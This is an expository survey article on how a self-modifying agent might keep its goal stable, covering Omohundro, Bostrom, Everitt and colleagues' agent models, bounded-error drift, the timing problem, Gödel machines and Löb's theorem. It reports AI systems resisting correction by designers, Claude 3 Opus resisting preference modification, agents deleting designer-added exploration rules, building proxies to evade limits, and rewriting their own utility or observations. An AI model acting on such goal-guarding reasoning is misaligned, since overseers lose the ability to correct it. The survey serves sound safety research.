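# Keeping a Goal Stable Under Self-Modification: Methods and Their Costs

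## What it means for a goal to survive self-modification

Goal stability under self-modification is the problem of how an agent that can change itself might keep pursuing the goal it started with. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for the results it expects from them, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. People change themselves slowly and rather clumsily, through schooling, habit and medicine. A program with access to its own code could in principle rewrite any part of itself, including the part that holds its goal, and the rewritten program could then do the same. When researchers began to ask in the 2000s what would happen to the goal, the question was mostly a thought experiment. It is less so now, because AI systems already revise their own prompts, tools, memories and update rules from one trial to the next, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) point out in *On the Statistical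 Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

### The agent and its parts

Most of the theory assumes an agent with four parts. A world-model predicts what each available action would lead to. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, or to each whole history of the world, with higher numbers for those that are better by the agent's goal. A decision rule picks an action, normally the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability the world-model assigns to each outcome. A learning rule revises the world-model as evidence comes in.

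The usual argument for expressing a goal as numbers is that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person travels in circles, paying for every leg, and never ends up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem of economics, an agent without such loops behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) is less concerned about inconsistency. An agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit it loses little from a few inconsistencies, and it saves the effort of removing them. So the utility function is probably best treated as an idealisation that fits some agents much better than others.

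All four parts can change. Wang and colleagues list five things that a self-improving learner can alter: its update rules, the range of hypotheses it can represent, its internal wiring, the machinery it runs on, and the filter that approves further alterations. The utility function is not on the list because the agent uses it to judge edits, making one only when it can prove that the edit raises utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, published by the same three researchers the following year (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), gives a different list that includes the agent's memory and its "reward or utility interface". Once the agent can change its standard for judging edits, it is no longer obvious how a change to that standard should be judged.

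A terminal goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else; *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the equally common name "final goal". For example, a woman looking after her elderly father may have his being well as a terminal goal. She drives him to the clinic on Thursdays only as a means to that goal, and would stop if the doctor made house calls. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own goal, decision rule, learning method or concepts. The woman modifies herself a little when she trains as a nurse, and would do so more drastically by taking a drug that stopped her caring about her father. A successor is the later version of an agent that results from a self-modification, or a new agent that the original builds. The woman after her training is a successor of the woman before it, and a carer she hires and instructs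 is close to being one too.

Counting new agents as successors matters because a system may build one to get around limits on self-modification. If designers bar a capable system from its own code, or even give it a revulsion against editing itself, Omohundro expects it to build a proxy that runs the changed computation on its behalf.

A property is reflectively stable if an agent that could remove it from itself would choose to keep it. The woman's concern for her father is reflectively stable because she would turn down the drug. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky states the test in terms of successors: the agent will build only those that resemble it in the relevant respect. An agent can fail this test even if it approves of successors like itself. A satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility is good enough, would approve of building another satisficer. But it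 might equally approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the best plan it can find, since the maximiser's results would presumably be good enough too. Satisficing can therefore disappear at the first rewrite, even though the satisficer had no objection to keeping it. A reflectively stable goal also need not be a good one, since an agent that wants only paperclips, and builds only agents that want paperclips, meets the test.

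### Why an agent would guard its goal

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He uses "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

A self-modification affects every decision the agent makes afterwards. The agent wants to improve itself because a change such as a faster algorithm would help with all of those decisions, but a changed goal would affect them all too. The agent evaluates a proposed change as it would any other action, by predicting the outcome and scoring it with its current utility function. A successor with a different goal would pursue that goal instead, so less of what the present agent wants would come about. The change therefore scores badly, and the agent declines it. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent to which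 an arsonist suggests the goal of burning books. If the agent accepted, it would fail at its original goal and then work against it.

A hypothetical agent that wants paperclips might expect to make a million of them if it keeps its goal, but only ten thousand, all before the switch, if it changes its goal to collecting stamps. Even if its successor would assemble the finest stamp collection in the world, the stamps don't count in the comparison, because the agent doesn't want stamps when it makes the choice. The agent can decide to keep its goal just by comparing the numbers of paperclips, without being attached to the goal or disliking change.

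In the best-known illustration, Yudkowsky (*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*) supposes that somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would go on to kill, which he now considers a terrible outcome. The later Gandhi would be quite satisfied with his new life, but that gives the present Gandhi no reason to take the pill.

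The Gandhi example works only if Gandhi knows what the pill does. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses the philosopher Totschnig's work on the subject, sets out two conditions: the agent cares only about maximising its utility function, and it is clever enough to predict that a given action would alter that function. *Preference stability* adds that a less advanced agent may fail the second condition. Such an agent might have the motive Omohundro describes for keeping its goal stable and still be unable to tell which rewrites would preserve it.

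Other critics deny that rationality gives an agent any motive to preserve its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent that abandons its goal breaks no rule of means-end reasoning. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and leaves the wall half finished on the second, when she no longer wants it blue, so she never neglects a goal she has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly chose not to get one.

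The critic seems right about Marian if she cares on Monday what the wall will look like on Wednesday, as most people will imagine. But imagining her that way assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether an agent scores the future by the goal it has today or discounts any failure that comes after the goal is gone. Formal models of self-modification define this difference precisely. Omohundro's conclusion follows for agents of the first kind. Whether a particular AI is one of them depends on how its makers built and trained it, and Rhyss grants in the same discussion that there may be good reasons of that sort to expect goals to persist. The objection does weaken the claim that any rational agent, however alien, must guard its goal.

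Where the argument does hold, a slightly wrong terminal goal will persist too, because greater intelligence only helps an agent repair what it can recognise as an error. According to Yudkowsky, a self-improving system that has trouble with general relativity will probably fix this without help, since a better grasp of physics serves nearly any goal. A system that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing will not fix that, because by its own standard nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the same applies to flawed decision rules and priors, the probabilities an agent starts from before it has seen any evidence.

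### When an agent would change its goal anyway

Bostrom calls the tendency "goal-content integrity" and states it more cautiously. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent them from being changed. That reason can be outweighed, and it applies only to final goals. Any sensible agent constantly revises its subgoals, as the woman would with the Thursday drive.

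Within those limits, Bostrom ranks the tendency above self-preservation. A software agent can copy itself, move between machines, swap memories and download skills. It may not need any particular body or program to survive, but it does need something with the same goal to carry on. Bostrom suggests that in a population of such agents, it might make more sense to identify individuals by their goals than by their memories or hardware.

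Bostrom then allows four kinds of exception, and Omohundro's lecture has versions of three. The first is signalling. An agent that others can inspect may gain by actually adopting a new goal, such as keeping its past promises, because partners will then trust it with deals they would otherwise refuse. In Omohundro's version, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a desire for revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, and lets its enemies see this. The second exception arises when other people have preferences about what the agent wants, and the agent has reason to satisfy or frustrate them. Third, an agent may have goals about its own goals. A person may have the final goal of becoming someone moved by compassion, and Omohundro gives the extreme case of a utility function that rewards the agent for setting its stored utility function to zero. Fourth, an agent may delete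 part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

In each of these cases, the agent serves its present goal by replacing it. This is consistent with Omohundro's reasoning, but it undermines the prediction people usually draw from it, that agents will preserve their goals. An agent that adopts vengefulness as a deterrent remains vengeful even when deterrence fails and revenge is pointless. Omohundro regards the exceptions as odd cases, which is fair for the self-erasing utility function, but signalling looks less unusual if many agents can read one another's code.

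Humans don't fit the theory that agents protect their goals from change. Bostrom notes that people often seem content to let their values drift. For example, some adults decide to have a child expecting that parenthood will make them love someone they do not yet care about. They may already have had a final goal of becoming that sort of person, or they may never have known their goals well enough to guard them.

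### Three ways to lose a goal

So far, losing a goal has meant replacing it with another. A system can also lose a goal while the goal's wording stays the same, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

The statement of the goal may change. The arsonist's suggestion changes it, and a copying error or an outsider's deliberate edit would too. In the domestic case, the woman comes to want her father's house more than his health.

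The statement of a goal may stay the same while its meaning changes. An agent describes the world using a set of objects, properties and states, called its ontology, and learning can change that set. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives the example of a system told to care about humans. Without anyone changing its goal, the system learns from how people use the word that "human" also applies to some artificial minds. The woman might face a similar problem if her father developed dementia. "What he wants" could then mean what he wanted before the illness or what he wants now, and she had never had to choose between them. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology might have to carry its goal over into the new one.

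A goal may also keep its wording and meaning but stop controlling behaviour. The woman would still say, sincerely, that her father comes first, but work has filled her week and she has stopped visiting him. Bostrom observes that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be integrated with its decision-making processes. By that standard, a utility function stored in a file but never used in decisions is not one of the agent's motivations. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a learner takes in both task reward and human correction, and its self-edits gradually shrink the weight on correction towards zero. The updating procedure still runs and the system still looks competent, but correction affects it less and less.

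Omohundro's argument implies that an agent has good reason to resist a change to the statement of its goal if it foresees the change. The argument offers much weaker protection when the goal's meaning shifts, because the shift looks to the agent like ordinary learning, which it wants. Once a goal stops influencing decisions, that goal can no longer motivate the agent to restore it, so the agent would have had to act while the goal still guided its decisions.

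### What protection costs

Every way of protecting a goal requires the agent, or the people around it, to give something up. In the simplest case, the agent gives up improvements to itself. Suppose a different pill would double Gandhi's powers of persuasion but had a one-in-fifty chance of making him violent. If he insists on being certain that his values won't change, he must refuse it, along with every other pill whose effects he can't fully trace. *Preference stability* describes an agent in this position, which knows of no self-improvement that would preserve its preferences but would adopt one if it found it.

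If new evidence can change what a goal refers to, an agent can protect the goal by taking in less evidence. Its learning may then slow or stop, leaving it to rely on a picture of the world that grows steadily more out of date.

A related problem is that an agent may treat different situations as the same because its goal never required it to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues warn that a system optimising for a narrow measure may discard whatever seems unnecessary for reward, including what it would need to represent consent or deception. A later instruction about consent would then be meaningless to it.

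Keeping a goal stable also takes resources. Omohundro expects a careful system to model itself in detail before it changes anything, which takes computation and time. Storing the goal takes resources too, enough in Bostrom's fourth exception that the agent discards part of it.

AI researchers worry most that an agent that protects its goal will resist correction. An agent that protects its goal from arsonists protects it equally from its own designers when they find a mistake in it. Corrigibility is willingness to be corrected, modified or shut down by the people authorised to do so. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, resisted an attempt to modify its preferences, and says that well-informed people had predicted such resistance in the 2000s. The result fits the prediction, but it can't establish that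 the model resisted because it compared futures under its present goal, as Omohundro described. Wang and colleagues think an agent can also become uncorrectable through its structure alone, without any motive to resist, if its earlier edits to itself have left it unable to learn from people's corrections.

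## Judging each change by the current goal

The simplest way to keep a goal stable is to let the agent decide which changes to make to itself. Omohundro argued informally that an agent that scores every proposed change by its current goal should turn down those that would harm that goal. Designers then don't have to block access to the goal or punish the agent for changing it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and found that it holds for one kind of utility maximiser but fails for two others whose definitions look very similar.

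### An action that also chooses the next agent

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and then receives an observation, called a percept, from the environment. The history is the record of all past actions and percepts, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action for any history. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible next percept, and its utility function assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over an endless future, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point of utility counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example, which an agent gets if its utility is 1 at every step.

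In most models of this type, the agent's actions affect only the environment. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, each action also specifies the policy that will choose the next action. A chess program might make a knight move and keep its current policy, or make the same move and switch to a different one. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, and its successor follows whichever policy is best by that function. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing what the policy would do and 0 to anything else.

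An agent can't choose its successor from all possible policies. Each policy has to specify a choice of successor for every history, so there would be more policies than there are policies to choose from. The agent therefore chooses from a list of named policies. Computer programs are the natural candidates, and some policies have no name.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation, changes its actions as it gains experience. But the rule it uses to map histories to actions stays the same, so it has only one policy.

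Everitt and colleagues deliberately let the agent make any modification at any step and know what each one would do. If even this agent declines the harmful changes, one with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong. They also assume that neither the utility function nor the belief depends on which modifications the agent has made, so there is no penalty for self-modification. They see this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that produces the same behaviour with less computation, and it would be hard to write a penalty that applied to every rewrite except the useful ones.

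### Three ways to score the future

An agent that can modify itself must make two choices when it evaluates a plan. It can score future events with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. It can also assume either that its current policy will keep choosing its actions or that whatever policy it has installed by then will choose them. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they make these choices.

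The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that point. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if it would keep following its current policy even after modifying itself. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified self would do.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility function is to collect that reward. The designer hopes the program will look for good chess moves, but instead it finds a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, while a successor with its utility fixed at 1 earns only 0.1 per step because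 it has no reason to play well. The program can play one last good move as it makes the change.

| Agent | Utility function it scores with | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Theorem 14 in the paper shows that this result isn't specific to the chess example. A policy that always sets utility to 1 scores 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, so no other policy can beat it from any history. The result would be the same if the hedonistic agent predicted its successor's moves correctly, because the new utility function gives those moves the maximum score too. After the change, the agent has no reason to play chess. Everitt and colleagues worry most about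 a version that cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, which might be hard to stop. The agent could also be indifferent to being shut down.

The ignorant agent values the two options equally. To prove this in general (Theorem 15), Everitt and colleagues compare two plans that are identical except that one includes an extra modification. The ignorant agent expects the same policy to act afterwards in both cases, so it predicts the same actions and percepts. It also scores them with the same function, so the totals are equal. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid damaging itself, and may replace itself with something useless merely because two options tied.

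The realistic agent refuses because it forecasts the loss from a successor that would play badly. Theorem 16 extends this to a chain of successors, with a proof that goes one step at a time. The original policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose that the policy in charge at some later step still chooses optimally by the original utility function, and that it is considering a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The belief gives every percept a probability above zero, so that one bad choice lowers the expected total. The original policy was also available as a successor and would have scored strictly higher. An agent that chooses optimally can't take the worse of the two, so the successor it installs must also choose optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

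An earlier proof, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showed that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function, provided that it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Under this condition, the agent leaves itself unchanged whenever there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result therefore establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. This is more useful for safety because it rules out bad outcomes instead of showing only that a good one is possible.

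### What the theorem protects

The realistic agent may still change its utility function. Theorem 16 guarantees only that its successors will act optimally in the situations that its actual choices lead to. The chess program could adopt a goal that differs from the old one only in games that begin with an opening it never plays. It would expect to do just as well by its current goal, so the theorem doesn't rule out the change. Such changes are harmless as long as the agent is right about which situations will never arise. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) builds a similar agent and likewise describes it as having an incentive to keep its successors' reward functions equivalent to its own. The paper adds that this is no absolute guarantee, and in some of its simulations the agent fails to preserve its reward function.

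The theorem also doesn't cover changes made to the agent from outside. Everitt and colleagues refer to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for a model in which the environment can rewrite the agent. Orseau and Ring had studied self-modifying agents, whose actions select their next program, several years earlier. One of their ways of scoring the future is equivalent to the realistic one.

Another gap is that an agent can leave its utility function alone and corrupt what goes into it. The chess program might keep its original goal of collecting reward but tamper with the chessboard program so that it rewards lost games. Orseau and Ring use the term "delusion box" for anything that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. As Hibbard reports their argument, a reward-seeking agent compares the reward it would get with the box and without it. Suppose the box, if it exists, gives a reward of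 1 per step, while honest work gives 0.8 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent then does better by trying to use the box once it is more than five-sixths sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world rather than its raw observations. A dog owner who cares whether the dogs are happy gains nothing from a film of happy dogs, because the owner knows that it is a film.

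### The assumptions that carry the result

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". They measure any agent's performance by the utility it can expect according to its original utility function, taking into account all the changes it will make to itself, and the realistic agent maximises exactly that quantity. The theorem adds that the agent's successors will also choose well, but most of the result follows from how the agent is defined. The practical difficulty is building an agent that fits the definition.

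*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reduces the requirements to three, and points out that common designs in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial, error and reward, fail to meet them. First, the agent must predict possible futures and evaluate them with its current utility function. Model-free systems don't do this, because they learn which actions have brought reward without predicting what the actions lead to. Second, the agent must be able to predict how a modification would change its later behaviour. Q-learning fails here because it values each action as if it will choose the best actions from then on, whatever it would really do. In this respect it resembles the ignorant agent. Third, the utility function must not itself favour modification. A utility function that the agent has learned may well fail this requirement, and Bostrom's case of a person whose goal is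 to acquire different goals would fail it too.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that a reinforcement learning system built to optimise its utility of the moment at every step has the hedonistic agent's incentive to change what counts as utility. They concede that their agent knows more than a real one would, since it knows in advance which of its actions are self-modifications and what each would do. They name learning this from experience as an important next step for the theory.

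The method also assumes exact optimality, which is a fragile assumption. Even when every assumption holds, the method has a drawback.

### What the realistic agent gives up

Everitt and colleagues list three problems with the realistic agent, all of which arise because the original utility function may not be exactly what the designers want the agent to maximise. The agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct any mistake they made in the function. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring.

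Exploring means trying an option that doesn't look like the best one in order to find out more. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might have two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. Lever B gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that it gives 1. If the agent always pulls A, it expects a total discounted reward of 6. If it tries B once, it has a 5 per cent chance of a total of 10, and a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing on that pull and going back to A, for a total of 5.4. The average is 5.63, so the agent never tries B. It would do so only if it put the chance above about 13 per cent.

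This is rational if 5 per cent is a good estimate, but the agent can't find out whether it is, because all its evidence will come from lever A. One standard remedy is to make the agent pick an action at random every so often. Suppose the designers add a rule that makes the agent pull B on one step in ten until it has tried B once. If B is the good lever, the rule raises the agent's true expected total from 6 to about 8.1.

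By the agent's own estimate, though, the rule lowers the total from 6 to about 5.8. A realistic agent that can edit itself will compare those numbers and delete the rule. It will also believe the deletion was a good idea, since it never sees evidence against it. Yudkowsky's point was that an agent won't repair flawed priors, but here the agent may go further and remove the mechanism that would have repaired them.

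A better prior would solve the problem in the case of two levers, but designers add exploration because they don't know in advance which of the agent's beliefs are wrong. In this example, the agent protects its goal but loses the chance to discover a much better way of achieving it.

### Small errors that grow

No real agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent can come very close to perfect choice without coming close to preserving its goal.

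They keep the model of Everitt and colleagues but allow the agent's choices to fall short of the best available by up to a small amount, ε. An agent with this flaw that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best at every step, however long it runs. An agent that can modify itself has no such protection. By step t, the expected value it has lost from that point onwards can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

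To prove the bound, suppose the agent's self-modifications reduce its total by δ, counted from step t. Discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ as seen from the first step. The agent's choice at the first step is within ε of the best, so the discounted loss is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The other part of the formula is a ceiling, since an agent can't lose more than the highest total it could have had.

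With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps, reaching roughly 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, and its ceiling of 10 at step 67. For example, the agent could choose a successor that behaves perfectly through step 66 and achieves nothing afterwards. At the first step, the agent values that loss at 10 × 0.9^66, which is slightly less than 0.01, so the choice falls within its margin of error. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound still reaches its ceiling, now 100, but not until about step 918.

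These figures are averages over what the agent might observe, and in an unlucky case the damage can come much sooner. Suppose some first observation has a chance of one in a thousand, and a successor is useless after that observation but perfect otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses only 0.009 on average by switching to this successor, which is again within the margin. But if the observation occurs, the agent has lost nearly everything by the second step.

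Errors of knowledge behave differently. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that always choose the best action according to their own beliefs and goals, but are mistaken about something. If the utility function is wrong by up to ε for any history, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. If the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound is about 1.65. Neither bound grows with time, and nor does the bound for an agent that discounts the future too steeply. Such an agent makes no changes that look bad according to its slightly wrong beliefs or goals, so its successors are no more mistaken than it was.

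The contrast is useful, although the errors are measured in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A small error in the goal stays small, but an agent that is slightly careless in judging changes may end up with a goal unrelated to the original. When an agent judges its own changes to keep its goal stable, it seems better to work on the quality of that judgement than on small refinements to the goal.

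Still, the bound describes only the worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that it is close to exact, since some agent that meets the theorem's conditions loses at least γ times the bound. This happens only if all the agent's small errors lead up to one ruinous handover, and they note that not every such agent will do so badly. For mistaken utility functions and beliefs, they also calculate the loss from random errors, which is within a constant factor of the worst case. They leave that calculation for careless choices to future work, so the theorem doesn't establish whether typical errors of that kind would build up or cancel out.

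The result may be too pessimistic because it also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. On the other hand, Tětek and colleagues doubt that awareness of its own carelessness would make the agent in their model more hesitant to rewrite itself, because it would reason about that carelessness just as carelessly.

How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that much less about later steps, they have lost only 0.01 as measured from the first step. If they added the discount only to make the calculation manageable, as Tětek and colleagues think more likely, the agent has thrown away a future that its designers valued as much as the present.

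### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues prove what an agent will do if it scores the future realistically, but they don't prove that a rational agent has to score it that way. The timing problem concerns that unproven claim, and is the objection behind the story of Marian and her half-painted wall, which Rhyss, Ward and Semler published in 2025.

The three philosophers are attacking the idea that almost any agent, whatever it wants, has a reason to keep its goal because keeping it is useful. This is a claim about instrumental rationality, which a person displays, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". The philosophers distinguish this from choosing one's ends for good reasons. A theory meant to cover every possible goal can't assume that the agent has good reasons for its goal, so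 it can rely only on the link between means and ends. They argue that this link doesn't oblige an agent to keep its goal.

If they are right, the Gandhi example is less helpful than it looks. Gandhi believes that killing is wrong, which gives him a reason to refuse the pill beyond wanting fewer deaths. A paperclip maximiser doesn't think it would be wrong to stop making paperclips. People may also suffer if they give up what matters to them, whereas an AI might have no well-being to lose.

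Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Judged by Monday's goal, abandoning it led to one failure and keeping it would have led to none. On the view behind the timing problem, there were no failures in either case, because by Tuesday the goal was no longer hers. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. The objection is only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational.

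The most direct reply, given by Marian's critic, is that she made her mistake when she decided, while she still wanted the wall blue. The three philosophers anticipate this reply. They agree that it's normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of the means it will need later, as Marian would if she threw away her paint. But they think a goal is a special case, because an agent that loses its goal can no longer fail at it. The critic isn't persuaded, because an agent can be irrational without ever failing at a goal it currently has. It only has to see that a step is necessary for what it wants and decline to take it, as Marian does on the first day.

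Other critics translate the dispute into utility functions to make each side's assumptions easier to see. They suspect that the objection describes an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent would be indifferent between two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, even if one of them also switched its goal to cakes. An agent that adds up paperclips over its whole future would prefer the action that keeps its goal. These critics have also compared Marian with the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. That comparison seems unfair, since the hedonistic agent changes its goal in order to score higher, and nobody claims that Marian gains anything by losing hers.

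A closer translation would be an agent that judges the future by its current goal but counts failures only while it has that goal. Ronya's two options then tie at zero, because the goal is to avoid failing at something. The tie disappears if the goal is to accumulate something. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and counts only those it makes while it still wants them, will reach a higher total if it keeps wanting them. So even an agent that accepts the philosophers' point about timing might have a motive to preserve its goal, depending on what the goal is.

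Some critics go further and deny that Marian has a goal at all in the usual sense. On their view, having a goal means having a mechanism that steers one's choices towards futures in which the goal comes true. Such a mechanism would also steer away from giving up the goal, so if Marian doesn't mind losing hers, she never had much of a goal. Defenders of the objection answer that a terminal goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and that we shouldn't assume an unfamiliar mind would hold on to its goals as people do. This part of the dispute is at least partly about the word "goal". It doesn't affect the engineering question, because a programmer could presumably write either kind of agent.

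In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires. This bias is compatible with the timing problem, since an agent can lean towards an option that rationality doesn't require. But it suggests that the objection, even if correct, may affect what we can call irrational more than it affects what agents do.

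Learning that an AI was indifferent to keeping its goal would not be reassuring either. The ignorant agent is also indifferent, so a tie between two options is enough to make it replace itself with something useless.

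## Accepting only changes that are proved safe

In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues describe, an agent that is only slightly careless in judging changes to itself loses its goal altogether. One remedy is for the agent to change itself only when it can prove, in steps a machine can check, that the change will serve its current goal. In its technical research agenda, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment) points out that engineers already use formal logic for some software that must not fail, such as autopilots. MIRI suggests that an AI might need something similar before it makes a dangerous change to itself.

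### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself.

The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the world, perhaps using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and needn't be very good at it. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements it may assume. Some axioms describe the hardware, for example how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Others specify the reward for each kind of input, the resources each computation uses, and whatever the designers know about how the environment responds. The axioms also include the machine's own initial code and its utility function, which is normally the expected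 total reward over the rest of its life. Schmidhuber shows how to write a program that contains a full description of itself.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs line by line. Each new line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so a false step can't get in.
2. These small programs also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
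3. The searcher checks whether the latest line is the "target theorem". This states that running *switchprog* now would give higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it is, the machine runs *switchprog* at once. If not, the search goes on.

To pass the comparison in the third step, a rewrite must do more than improve on the current software, because a machine that leaves its software alone will keep searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 points of utility, but the machine would otherwise find one tomorrow that adds 8, and waiting would lose 1 point. Leaving the software alone is then worth 7, so the machine can't prove the target theorem for today's rewrite. For this reason Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes the test globally optimal, although only relative to the axioms and the original search method.

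The machine scores both options by its present utility function, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does, but it needs a proof, whereas that agent needs only an estimate. The proof requirement has no special protection, so *switchprog* may delete the proof searcher if the machine first proves that it would do better without one.

### Why a prover can't simply trust its successor

The method has a problem when the successor will also act on proofs. The parent has to decide whether to rely on proofs that nobody has written yet, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far it can rely on them.

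Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who reasons in T presumably believes that whatever T proves is true, so one might expect T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every statement φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) presents the theorem as a limit on self-trust. T can prove □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if T proves it, only if T can already prove φ. If φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's earlier result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

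The short proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to build a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). It can also prove that it proves this, and from there it gets □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. T can verify that a proof is a proof, so it proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with the first step, this gives □ψ → □φ.
3. Now suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it proves ψ.
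4. Having proved ψ, T can prove □ψ. With □ψ → φ from the third step, it proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) works out what this means for an agent that builds others like itself. Such agents are called "tiling" because each approves a successor with the same goal, like a pattern of repeating tiles. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and must keep the pressure in a tank below a limit. It opens or closes a valve only if T proves that the pressure will stay safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also relies on proofs in T.

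The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, the agent needs to conclude that b really is safe, so it needs the implication □(b is safe) → (b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved the implication for every possible action, T would also prove that opening all the valves at once is safe.

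The agent could get round this by working out and checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but MIRI points out that a successor it could predict this way would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and reasoning about a successor too capable to simulate is called Vingean reflection. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) criticize the standard theory of expected utility for ignoring the principle. The realistic agent is an example, since it can foresee everything its successor will do.

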